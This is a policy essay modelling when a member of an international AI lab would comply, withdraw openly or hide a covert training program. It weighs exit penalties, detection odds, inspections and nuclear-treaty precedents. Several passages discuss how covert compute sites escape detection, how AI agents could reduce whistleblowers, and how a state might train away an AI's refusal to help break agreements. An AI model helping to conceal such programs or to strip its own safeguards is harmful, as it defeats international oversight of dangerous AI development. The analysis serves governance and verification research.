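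The British atomic bomb is a close precedent. William Penney, who later led Britain's own weapons work, was among the British scientists who worked at Los Alamos during the Second World War. An American law of August 1946 cut Britain off from atomic information. The British government secretly decided in January 1947 to build a bomb and tested one in October 1952.

Another member of the British mission, Klaus Fuchs, passed secrets to the Soviet Union. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* concludes that espionage probably sped up the Soviet bomb, but that the Soviets could have built one within a few years anyway. Knowledge saved time, but Britain and the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and plants to produce fissile material. Chips would be the comparable obstacle for AI.

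How much a member could take home depends on how the lab shares its work. *Five Counterintuitive Insights from Plan A* roughly estimates that a covert project could obtain and use 38% of AI progress if developers publish all their training code and algorithms, 24% if selected auditors see them and pass on only safety information, and 7% if the auditors work in near-total isolation. A lab that employs engineers from every member would probably be closer to the first arrangement than the last. It could restrict what each country's staff see, but that might frustrate them as West Germany frustrated Brazil.

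A commenter on AI Futures Project's announcement raised a related problem with stationing Chinese and American researchers in each other's labs. If the researchers discovered a very efficient way to build superintelligence, both governments would know it, and either could run the system without the other knowing.

Membership also makes a secret program harder to hide. Inspectors would have access to the member's declared sites, and colleagues from other states would know its best engineers by name and notice if several went home and disappeared from view. Koopmanschap and Barten found that two of the eight proposals they compared include monitoring where AI researchers work. The people running a hidden project might also want to use the lab's own models, but AI Futures' modellers think they would have great difficulty using them for forbidden research without being noticed.

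Which effect is stronger depends on what the member lacks. A state with plenty of chips but little experience gains a lot from the lab's methods, so membership could make a covert program much more attractive to it. A state with good engineers but few chips gains less from that knowledge, and the extra scrutiny probably outweighs the gain.

### Smaller programs and fewer witnesses

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) suggests that outsiders can probably see much of frontier AI development while it takes many thousands of advanced chips, but that this could change. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation. If the requirement fell by two-thirds every year, a capability that takes 100,000 chips now would take about 11,000 in two years and 1,200 in four, moving it from the bottom row of the table to near the second. Founders could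 lower the ceiling to keep up, but they would then have to find much smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden facilities is the first part of enforcement to fail as this happens, well before tracking new chips or watching known ones. Astral Codex Ten expects that agreements between states that don't trust each other will become impossible once academic hardware is enough to train a dangerous model.

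It is uncertain how quickly better algorithms would help a hidden program. Another commenter on *AI 2040* argued that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, which would mean that many improvements do little for a small project. The joint lab would benefit from better algorithms too, so a hidden program could become more capable every year without catching up. But a program meant to build a cyberweapon might not need to catch up, because a cyberweapon can work without being the best in the world.

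AI systems that do research could reduce the number of people who know about a program. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* lists leaks among the main objections to the idea that a developer could keep such work secret, since the risk rises with the number of people who are aware of it. If each of them independently had a one in 1,000 chance of telling outsiders in a given year, a program with 2,000 people would have an 86% chance of a leak each year. With 200 people the chance would be 18%, and with 20 it would be 2%. (In a police state the individual chance is presumably much lower, because Iraq employed several thousand people on its nuclear program without giving it away.)

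Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* makes the same point about weapons, which AI systems could develop without human workers who might blow the whistle. But a program that replaces people with AI agents needs more chips and a larger power supply to run the agents. Inspectors would have fewer witnesses, so they would have to depend more on this physical evidence.

The AI agents might also refuse to help. Scher and Thiergart suggest training AI systems to follow agreed principles, such as not helping anyone violate an international agreement. They think this is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of work, but perhaps extremely difficult for much more capable ones. A state with the model weights and enough skill could try to train the refusal away.

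A secret AI program is also harder to report when the government itself runs it. AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* considers a company that builds dangerous AI in secret. If the president doesn't know, a whistleblower may get the project shut down. If the president is already involved, he will probably regard the whistleblower as a traitor. In a covert national program, the government would be involved from the start, so whistleblowers would have to go to the lab or to another member state, and they would need somewhere safe to live afterwards.

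### Whether a lagging program is worth the risk

The usual reply to these worries is that a hidden program would be too far behind to matter. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising Plan A, report that about 99% of AI computing power is in large data centres that states could declare, and that a project using smuggled chips couldn't keep up with the open ones. AI Futures' modellers expect a covert project to have about one-thirtieth of the computing power that the leading companies had before the deal. If the joint lab started with as much computing power as those companies and doubled it each year while the hidden project stayed the same size, the lab would have 960 times as much as the hidden project after five years.

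This objection is strong for a state that wants to overtake the lab. In the model, it lowers the value of the hidden program. If that value fell from 12 to 4 in the worked example, the member would prefer hiding to complying only when the detection probability was below about 6%.

But a dissatisfied member may want a fallback in case the lab fails, rather than a way to win. That concern is realistic, since AI Futures itself estimates that the slowdown has about a 50% chance of collapsing or seriously degrading within ten years. If the lab did fail, a program several years behind it would be much better than none. Such a program could also be worth having for a narrower purpose such as cybersecurity, where Lohn notes that leading models already offer a tactical advantage.

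Any figure for the probability of detection is currently a guess. With serious inspections, other members would more likely than not discover a new site for 100,000 chips before it had produced much. They would probably miss a site for 1,000 chips, which could do little for now. At around 10,000 chips, the probability of detection could plausibly fall in the range where a heavier exit penalty leads a member to hide a program instead of withdrawing openly. Better algorithms will make sites of that size more valuable.

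### Building the same capability lawfully

A dissatisfied member may be able to get much of what it wants without secrecy. In Plan A, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek keep training models in monitored data centres, under a capability ceiling that both governments raise together. A national company with 10,000 chips would need eight years of continuous training to reach MacAskill's ceiling in a single run, so it could build and sell a series of models within the rules.

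Such an industry would put the state in a similar position to the nuclear hedgers. It would have the engineers, power connections and data centres to start a forbidden run soon after deciding to. The other members would know this, which might worry them, but they would also know where to look for such a run.

Inspectors would then need to know what the chips were computing, because a secret training run in a declared data centre is still a covert parallel program. Koopmanschap and Barten find that existing proposals focus more on this problem than on finding hidden sites. Scher and Thiergart describe data centres that keep a register of their chips' work, with verifiers repeating some of it on computers that both sides trust. They doubt that power consumption alone could show whether a chip was training a forbidden model. Cruder checks would catch some implausible claims. *Verifying International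 Agreements on AI* gives the example of a large AI company that claims to have spent a billion dollars' worth of computing on weather simulations.

MAGIC would leave members almost no legal way to hedge against relying on the lab. The same company with 10,000 chips could reach MAGIC's ceiling in three days, so a member could not keep a competitive AI industry without breaking the rules. It would have to depend entirely on the lab, leave, or hide what it was doing. An exit penalty would therefore put the most pressure on members of this kind of lab, where they would also need to hide the fewest chips to carry out a forbidden run.

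## Exit terms that make leaving openly better than hiding

The published designs for joint AI labs have no exit clauses, but two draft agreements to limit AI development do. Scher and colleagues wrote a full treaty that bans training above 10^24 FLOP, and Finke recommended terms for a similar cap. Neither agreement would create a joint lab, so a departing state would not lose shared models or a stake in a common project. They are still useful here because they take nearly opposite approaches to a member that wants to leave.

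### Two drafts with exit clauses

Scher and colleagues would let a state withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The state would have to give 12 months' notice and spend that year helping the other parties certify that it will be unable to build or run dangerous AI afterwards. It would have to hand over or permanently disable every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, along with any equipment for making advanced chips. If evidence later emerged that it was working towards superintelligence, the other parties could respond with sanctions, cyber sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes on its data centres. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the duties during the notice period go beyond any they could readily find in existing treaties.

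A state that leaves on these terms can build very little outside, so V, the value of being outside, is low. Suppose V falls from 18 to 6 in the worked example. Leaving is then worse than complying even with no exit penalty, so the member chooses only between complying and hiding. If the threat of force doubles the punishment for cheating to 40, hiding is better than complying when the detection probability is below about 0.16.

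The draft therefore depends on detection. It offers whistleblowers asylum and gives a state 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspected site. But these inspections require consensus on an executive council whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could apparently block an inspection of its own sites.

Scher and colleagues set such strict terms because they think that superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone, and that one state's departure could lead others to follow it into a race. Someone who shares those beliefs will not want to make leaving attractive. But under these terms, a state determined to build superintelligence has no reason to give notice that it is leaving.

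Finke recommends four months' notice of withdrawal and no surrender of chips. In Finke's scenario, an outsider that was far behind obtains enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and starts building a data centre. The members need to be free of the limit in time to stay ahead. Finke chose four months because developers have completed one frontier facility in about that time, although the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale data centre takes 12 months.

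This reasoning applies to an outsider that still has to build data centres. A departing member may already have them, and could start a large training run on the day its withdrawal takes effect.

Finke assumes that states comply mainly to protect their reputations, so both the exit penalty and the punishment for cheating are small. With an exit penalty of 3 and a punishment of 5, a member gets 15 from leaving and 10 from complying. It hides if the probability of detection is below about 0.19 and otherwise leaves openly. Under these terms, most dissatisfied members would leave openly instead of hiding, but the agreement would lose them.

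Finke would omit the exit clause if no outsider could catch up, partly because of the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty, which let no member leave before the end of 1936. But the treaty is weak evidence for locking members in, because Japan gave false tonnages for its cruisers while bound by it.

The usual figures for notice periods, six or twelve months, come from Koremenos and Nau's *Exit, No Exit* (2010). Helfer notes that most treaties in their sample are bilateral, so the figures are only a rough guide for a lab with many members.

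### Setting the exit penalty

In the original example, leaving is better than hiding as long as the exit penalty is below 42q − 2, which is 2 less than a hiding member's average loss from discovery (42q).

Founders could build the penalty from things they control, such as the member's invested capital, its vote and its access to future models. Charging a departing state what it already owes has precedents. Helfer notes that a state leaving the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea must still meet financial obligations it incurred as a party. The United Kingdom likewise agreed to pay its share of commitments the EU had made while the UK was a member.

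A single penalty is hard to set because it has to apply to members with different chances of being caught. Suppose two members differ only in that chance, q, which is 0.2 for the first and 0.3 for the second. The first will hide unless the penalty is below 6.4, and the second will leave unless the penalty is above 8. Both leave at a penalty of 5. At 10, the second complies and the first hides. A penalty of 7 is the worst choice, because the first hides and the second, which would have complied at 10, leaves.

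Founders who choose the low figure will lose some members that a higher figure would have kept. Easy exit also encourages threats to leave and, as Helfer notes, discourages other members from investing.

Threats to leave are partly a benefit, because they limit how much a powerful core group can take from weaker members. *Insuring the weak*, by Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans, models an organisation in which the core can outvote the weaker members and adopt policies at their expense. If leaving is free, the core can take no more from a weak member than that member gains from belonging. An exit penalty raises that limit. For example, a member that gains 10 from belonging and would lose 8 by leaving will put up with policies that take up to 18 from it, which can leave it worse off than if it had never joined.

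In their model, nobody needs to openly threaten to leave, because the core sees the danger and holds back. Their data on organisations founded between 1945 and 2014 fit this account, since exit clauses are more common where members decide by majority or weighted votes than where each has a veto. A lab in which the United States held 52% of the votes would be an obvious place for such a clause.

But a member that the lab can't replace could abuse the threat to leave. A state may normally revoke its notice of withdrawal at any time before it takes effect, so bluffing carries little risk. Founders could reduce the temptation by suspending a member's vote on new projects once it gives notice.

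A waiting period, during which no member may leave, would address the worry about investment. Two or three years would protect members while they paid for the first data centres. *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit* (Helfer, 2019) cites Barbara Koremenos's finding that treaties tend to have longer waiting periods where governments may later want to go back on a promise, and longer notice periods where members are tempted to cheat. But a member that becomes dissatisfied during the waiting period has no open way out, so founders should keep it short.

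### Charging according to reason or harm

A lower penalty for states with a good reason to leave would help a state that withdraws because its situation has changed. In Finke's view, an outsider with a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members might justify withdrawal under the Vienna Convention's rule on fundamental changes of circumstances. Courts have read that rule very narrowly, so a joint lab would do better to list such events in its own treaty.

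The 1936 naval treaty between Britain, France and the United States worked this way, although it adjusted the limits instead of the exit terms. It capped battleships at 35,000 tons but let the parties exceed the cap if an outsider did. After Japan refused in 1938 to say how big its new battleships were, the three countries raised the limit to 45,000 tons without any of them having to leave the treaty.

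The list of accepted reasons for leaving should consist of events that inspectors can confirm, such as another member's breach or an outsider's training run above the ceiling. A departing state would always approve its own reasons, and its former partners would probably have little sympathy for a state they had just outvoted. Limiting the list to confirmable events would exclude vaguer but possibly sincere complaints, for example that the lab has become a tool of its largest member.

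Founders could also base the exit charge on how much a departure would harm the other members, as Huysmans and Crombez proposed for federations. The Netherlands would then pay more to leave than a member that contributed only money, because losing access to its chipmaking machines would hurt the others more. The charge would still have to be low enough that leaving openly was better for the departing member than hiding a program.

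MacAskill's draft suggests instead basing the penalty on whether the former member goes on to train a large model. This is generous to a state that leaves over money or votes. It does little for a state that leaves to train a large model, since that state still faces the full penalty if it trains openly and might avoid it by training in secret. To get such a state to leave openly, founders would have to let it do at least part of what it wants after it leaves.

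### Inspection during the notice period

Inspectors could use the notice period to count the departing state's chips, check that it had deleted its copies of shared models, and interview engineers returning from the lab. Scher and colleagues provide for much more intrusive inspections, which end with the state giving up its capability. A lab could also inspect just to learn what the state would be able to do.

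That information helps answer the most serious objection to light exit penalties, which is that one departure could start a race. If inspectors found that a former member had 10,000 H100-equivalents, the others would know that it needed about eight years to complete a run of 10^27 FLOP. If it had 100,000, the run would take about ten months. In the first case, the others would have no need to rush. If the state had stayed and hidden its program, they would not know how many chips it had or how long the run would take, and they might assume the worst.

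Other agreements suggest that an agreement can survive a departure. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* argues that many organisations can survive the loss of an average member, and that a single exit often reflects only the politics of the state that left. The United States has twice given notice that it would leave the Paris Agreement on climate change, and Finke records no other state doing so. But whatever its exit clause, a lab built around American chips and money could hardly survive an American departure.

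The notice period also gives a government time to change its mind. The Paris Agreement barred any withdrawal from taking effect for four years. President Donald Trump announced the first American exit in June 2017, but it took effect only in November 2020, and his successor brought the country back 107 days later. However, a long notice period can keep a state in an agreement formally without making it comply. Trump had said in 2017 that the United States would stop implementing the agreement at once.

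Four months is probably enough to count chips in known data centres, but not to establish what a state did in the past. The IAEA spent nearly two years checking South Africa's nuclear history, even with the government's cooperation. A longer investigation would also make a member with something to hide less likely to give notice. To reassure a state that fears attack, as Iran does, the other members should at least promise not to sabotage its facilities while inspectors are present.

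### Duties that outlast membership

North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT led governments to look for duties that a state could not escape by leaving. In 2005 the European Union proposed that nuclear material and equipment supplied for peaceful use should stay under inspection after a withdrawal. Pierre Goldschmidt, a former deputy head of the IAEA, wanted the Security Council to decide in advance that inspections would continue in any state that withdrew after inspectors had found it in breach.

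In Resolution 1887, the UN Security Council (2009) adopted weaker versions of these ideas. It promised to address any notice of withdrawal without delay, and affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving. It also encouraged exporters to specify in their contracts that if the buyer left its inspection agreement, inspections of the goods would continue and the supplier could demand them back. The White House said the resolution included new provisions to deter withdrawal.

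The conditions work through contracts because the treaty is hard to change. Joyner explains in *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?* that Article X gives each party a right to withdraw unilaterally. A buyer can agree to extra conditions in return for a reactor without anyone amending that right. But the resolution only encourages exporters to include them, and a supplier still has to enforce them against a state that refuses. In *Full Text of UN Resolution 1874*, also from 2009, the UN Security Council demanded that North Korea immediately retract its withdrawal, but North Korea never did.

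A further weakness is that the supplier has the same right to demand its goods back whether the buyer withdraws or the IAEA finds it in breach. A state that expects to lose its equipment either way has less reason to choose lawful withdrawal. Goldschmidt's proposal is better in this respect because it singles out states that have already cheated.

A joint lab could make the same distinction in its chip contracts. Every departing member would accept continued inspection of the chips it had bought through the lab, but would have to return them only if it refused inspection or had broken the rules. Scher and colleagues mention chips that stop working unless several states renew their licences. Such chips would make this condition much easier to enforce, but some members would refuse to depend on hardware that others could switch off.

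Duties of this kind make a low exit penalty safer. If the other parties can enforce these duties, they answer Bednar's concern that a cheater could escape punishment by leaving. Investment treaties show that duties can still have force after a state leaves, since many protect existing investments for another ten to twenty years and let investors bring claims themselves. But such duties can't recover the lab's knowledge, because no contract can make engineers return what they have learned.

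### Temporary suspension

A member with a temporary problem may not need to leave. *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos, 2016) found escape clauses in 19% of a sample of international agreements and withdrawal provisions in 70%. Trade safeguards are the best-known escape clause. A lab could let a member suspend some duties for up to a year, openly and under inspection, and then return without reapplying.

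States that want a pause often take one without permission. In 2023, Russia suspended its participation in the New START nuclear treaty, which had no provision for suspension. It said it would keep to the limits on warheads but refused inspections. France acted in a more orderly way in 1966, when it left NATO's integrated military command but stayed in the alliance. Its allies were angry even though they had known of its intentions, but they knew what its position was. France rejoined the command in 2009.

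Suspending a ban on AI training has permanent effects. A government can restore a tariff limit after a year, but it cannot be expected to forget how to build a model it trained during the suspension. Suspension is therefore safer for duties such as paying contributions, sending staff or sharing research. If suspension must also cover the training ceiling, the lab could raise the ceiling for all members by a fixed amount, as the naval powers did in 1938.

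### Inspected national programs

Allowing members to run declared national programs makes complying more valuable. It also makes a hidden program less valuable, because the member already has much of the capability it would otherwise build in secret. Suppose this raises M from 10 to 13 and reduces H from 12 to 5. Hiding is then better than complying only if the detection probability is below about 0.08, compared with 0.24 before. An exit penalty above 5 is now enough to keep the member from leaving, whereas before it had to exceed 8.

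The NPT has long worked this way. Japan enriches uranium and owns tens of tonnes of separated plutonium, all under inspection, and has not built a bomb. Brazil's centrifuges, which the navy developed in secret, are now open to inspectors too.

National programs give a state a head start on forbidden work and compete with the lab for engineers and chips. If the head start raised the value of being outside from 18 to 20, the exit penalty would have to exceed 7 to keep the member in. National programs also bring much less benefit under a low ceiling like MAGIC's, because a program that can lawfully train only small models barely changes H.

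### Lower penalties for disclosure

None of these terms helps much with a member that has already started to cheat. Under the theory of self-reporting, violators who confess should get a lighter penalty, and the experience of two states that gave up nuclear programs shows how governments respond to such an offer.

South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before joining the NPT in July 1991, without mentioning them when it joined. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk disclosed the program to parliament and invited inspectors to go wherever they wanted. No government punished South Africa for the bombs. But it had not been a party to the treaty while it was building them, so it was not admitting a breach, and it had little left to lose. The end of apartheid did far more than the disclosure to restore its trade and standing.

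Libya is closer to the case of a cheating member. It had belonged to the NPT since 1975 and had bought centrifuge parts and a weapon design from Khan's network. In March 2003 it began secret talks with Britain and the United States. In October, a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya was intercepted, and in December the government announced that it was giving up its nuclear weapons program. The IAEA's board found Libya in breach but reported it to the Security Council only for information, and the United States lifted most of its economic sanctions in 2004.

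The discount was therefore real, though Libya had several reasons to take it. Years of sanctions over terrorism had hurt its economy, the invasion of Iraq had just begun, and Western intelligence services already knew a good deal about its purchases. Libya confessed when its chance of being caught was rising fast, which is when the smallest discount is needed, according to self-reporting theory.

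In 2011 NATO aircraft supported a rebellion against Muammar Gaddafi, and rebels killed him that October. The intervention was a response to his attacks on Libyans and had nothing to do with the nuclear program he had given up, but North Korean officials said Libya had been tricked into disarming. A lab can promise not to punish a member that discloses a covert program, but it can't guarantee that member's safety for the next decade. The promise will be more believable if disclosure lets the member keep something useful, such as by moving the hidden chips into a declared data centre instead of surrendering them.

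A generous discount may also encourage cheating, because a member could start a program and confess if inspectors came close to finding it. A lab could limit this by offering the discount only once, and only before it opens an investigation.

### Scheduled renegotiation

Some members will want to leave because the bargain has become unfair to them, and regular renegotiation gives them a chance to change it first. Helfer cites a study of 146 treaties, two-thirds of which had a fixed duration. The international coffee agreements, for example, lasted between five and seven years, and members expected to renegotiate them. A dissatisfied state may prefer to wait a year for new terms rather than accept an exit penalty or risk running a covert program.

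Finke proposes a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out when the cap could safely rise. The parties could then extend the agreement by two years or end it. Finke also warns that, with an end date, developers who expect the restrictions to lapse will prepare for that day. Scher and colleagues would hold a review every three years, but only the executive council could change the treaty. Other members could recommend amendments, which the council could ignore. Such a weak voice would probably do little to keep a dissatisfied state from looking for alternatives.

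Giving everyone a veto has problems too. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) describes how diplomats from 130 states spent four weeks negotiating a final document but failed to agree, largely because of a sentence about Iran. It was the third such conference in a row to fail. A joint lab could avoid this by having the old terms expire unless a large majority renewed them, although a few members could then end the lab by refusing to renew.

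Founders might also let members leave only during a short window after each review. This would protect the lab's work between reviews and still let outvoted members go. The International Labour Organization's conventions generally let a state leave only during one year in every ten. If the lab's windows were also ten years apart, a state that became dissatisfied in the second year would have to either comply or hide for eight years. For AI, even two years between windows seems long.

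### When a high exit penalty can stay

Lower exit penalties are unnecessary if cheating is a bad choice anyway. When exit penalties are too heavy for a member to consider leaving, it complies if the detection probability is above (H − C)/(H + M + S). The table gives this threshold for the original example and for a much more valuable hidden program, with M at 10 and C at 2.

| Value of the hidden program (H) | Punishment of 20 | Punishment of 40 | Punishment of 80 |
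|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.52 |

Better inspection and heavier punishment work well together against hidden programs of modest value. A lab that could detect 30% of such programs would not need to keep exit penalties low, and one that quadrupled the punishment for cheating would need to detect only 10%. This is most plausible under a high training ceiling like MacAskill's, because a member could break it within a year only at a large, conspicuous site. The punishment must also still apply after a cheater leaves, or Bednar's problem returns.

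A high exit penalty is much riskier under a ceiling as low as MAGIC's, where a breach is easy to hide. It is risky under any ceiling if the hidden program might give its owner a decisive advantage. Even with a punishment of 80, eight times the value of membership, the other members would then have to discover more than half of all such programs in time. Founders also have to ask whether they would really impose that punishment on their most powerful member. If they wouldn't, the lower punishments on the left of the table apply, and the thresholds are higher.

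As algorithms improve, a high exit penalty that was introduced alongside good detection might begin to encourage hiding after some years. The scheduled reviews would be a natural time to lower it.

### A sample package

A medium-sized member that buys its chips abroad might have 10,000 H100-equivalents, 4% of the votes and a detection probability of 0.15. If the lab forbids national programs and sets an exit penalty of 12, with the other values as in the original example, complying yields 10, leaving yields 6 and hiding yields 13.7, so the member hides.

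The founders could offer these terms instead:

| Term | Setting |
|---|---|
| National programs | Allowed below 10^27 FLOP, under inspection |
| Waiting period | No withdrawal in the first two years |
| Notice period | Six months, with chip counts and site visits |
| Exit penalty | Loss of invested capital, vote and access to future models |
| After leaving | Five years of inspection, and six months' warning before any run above 10^27 FLOP |
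| Discovered breach | The exit penalty plus a five-year ban on buying chips, even if the state has left |
| Disclosed breach | No chip ban for a first breach that the member reports before an investigation |
| Suspension | Up to a year for staff and contributions, but not for the training ceiling |
| Review | Every two years, with a vote on the ceiling and the exit penalty |

Suppose the exit penalty is now 6 and national programs raise M to 13 and reduce H to 5, as before. Complying yields 13, leaving yields 12 and hiding yields 10.3, so the member stays and keeps its promises.

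Four years later, the other members vote to restrict the country's access to the newest model, and its new government worries about a hostile neighbour. Membership is now worth 8 to it, and a hidden program is worth 9. Complying yields 8, hiding yields 9.45 and leaving still yields 12, so it gives notice of withdrawal. With the old exit penalty of 12, leaving would have yielded only 6, and it would have run a hidden program instead.

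The result depends on letting the former member train large models after a warning. Founders who think such training could be catastrophic will not agree to this. If they forbid it and the value of being outside falls from 18 to 13, leaving openly yields 7, so the member hides. The founders could still get the member to leave openly by cutting the exit penalty below 3.55, which means returning much of the member's capital.

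The package also fails if the member is good at hiding. With an exit penalty of 6, hiding becomes better than leaving once the probability of detection falls below about 0.08.

A member that has already built its secret site is even harder to bring into the open. It can't recover the 2 units it spent on concealment, so carrying on is worth 11.45 to it, while leaving is worth 12 minus any charge for the past breach. If that charge were above 0.55, the member would keep the secret, so the discount for disclosure would have to be almost complete.
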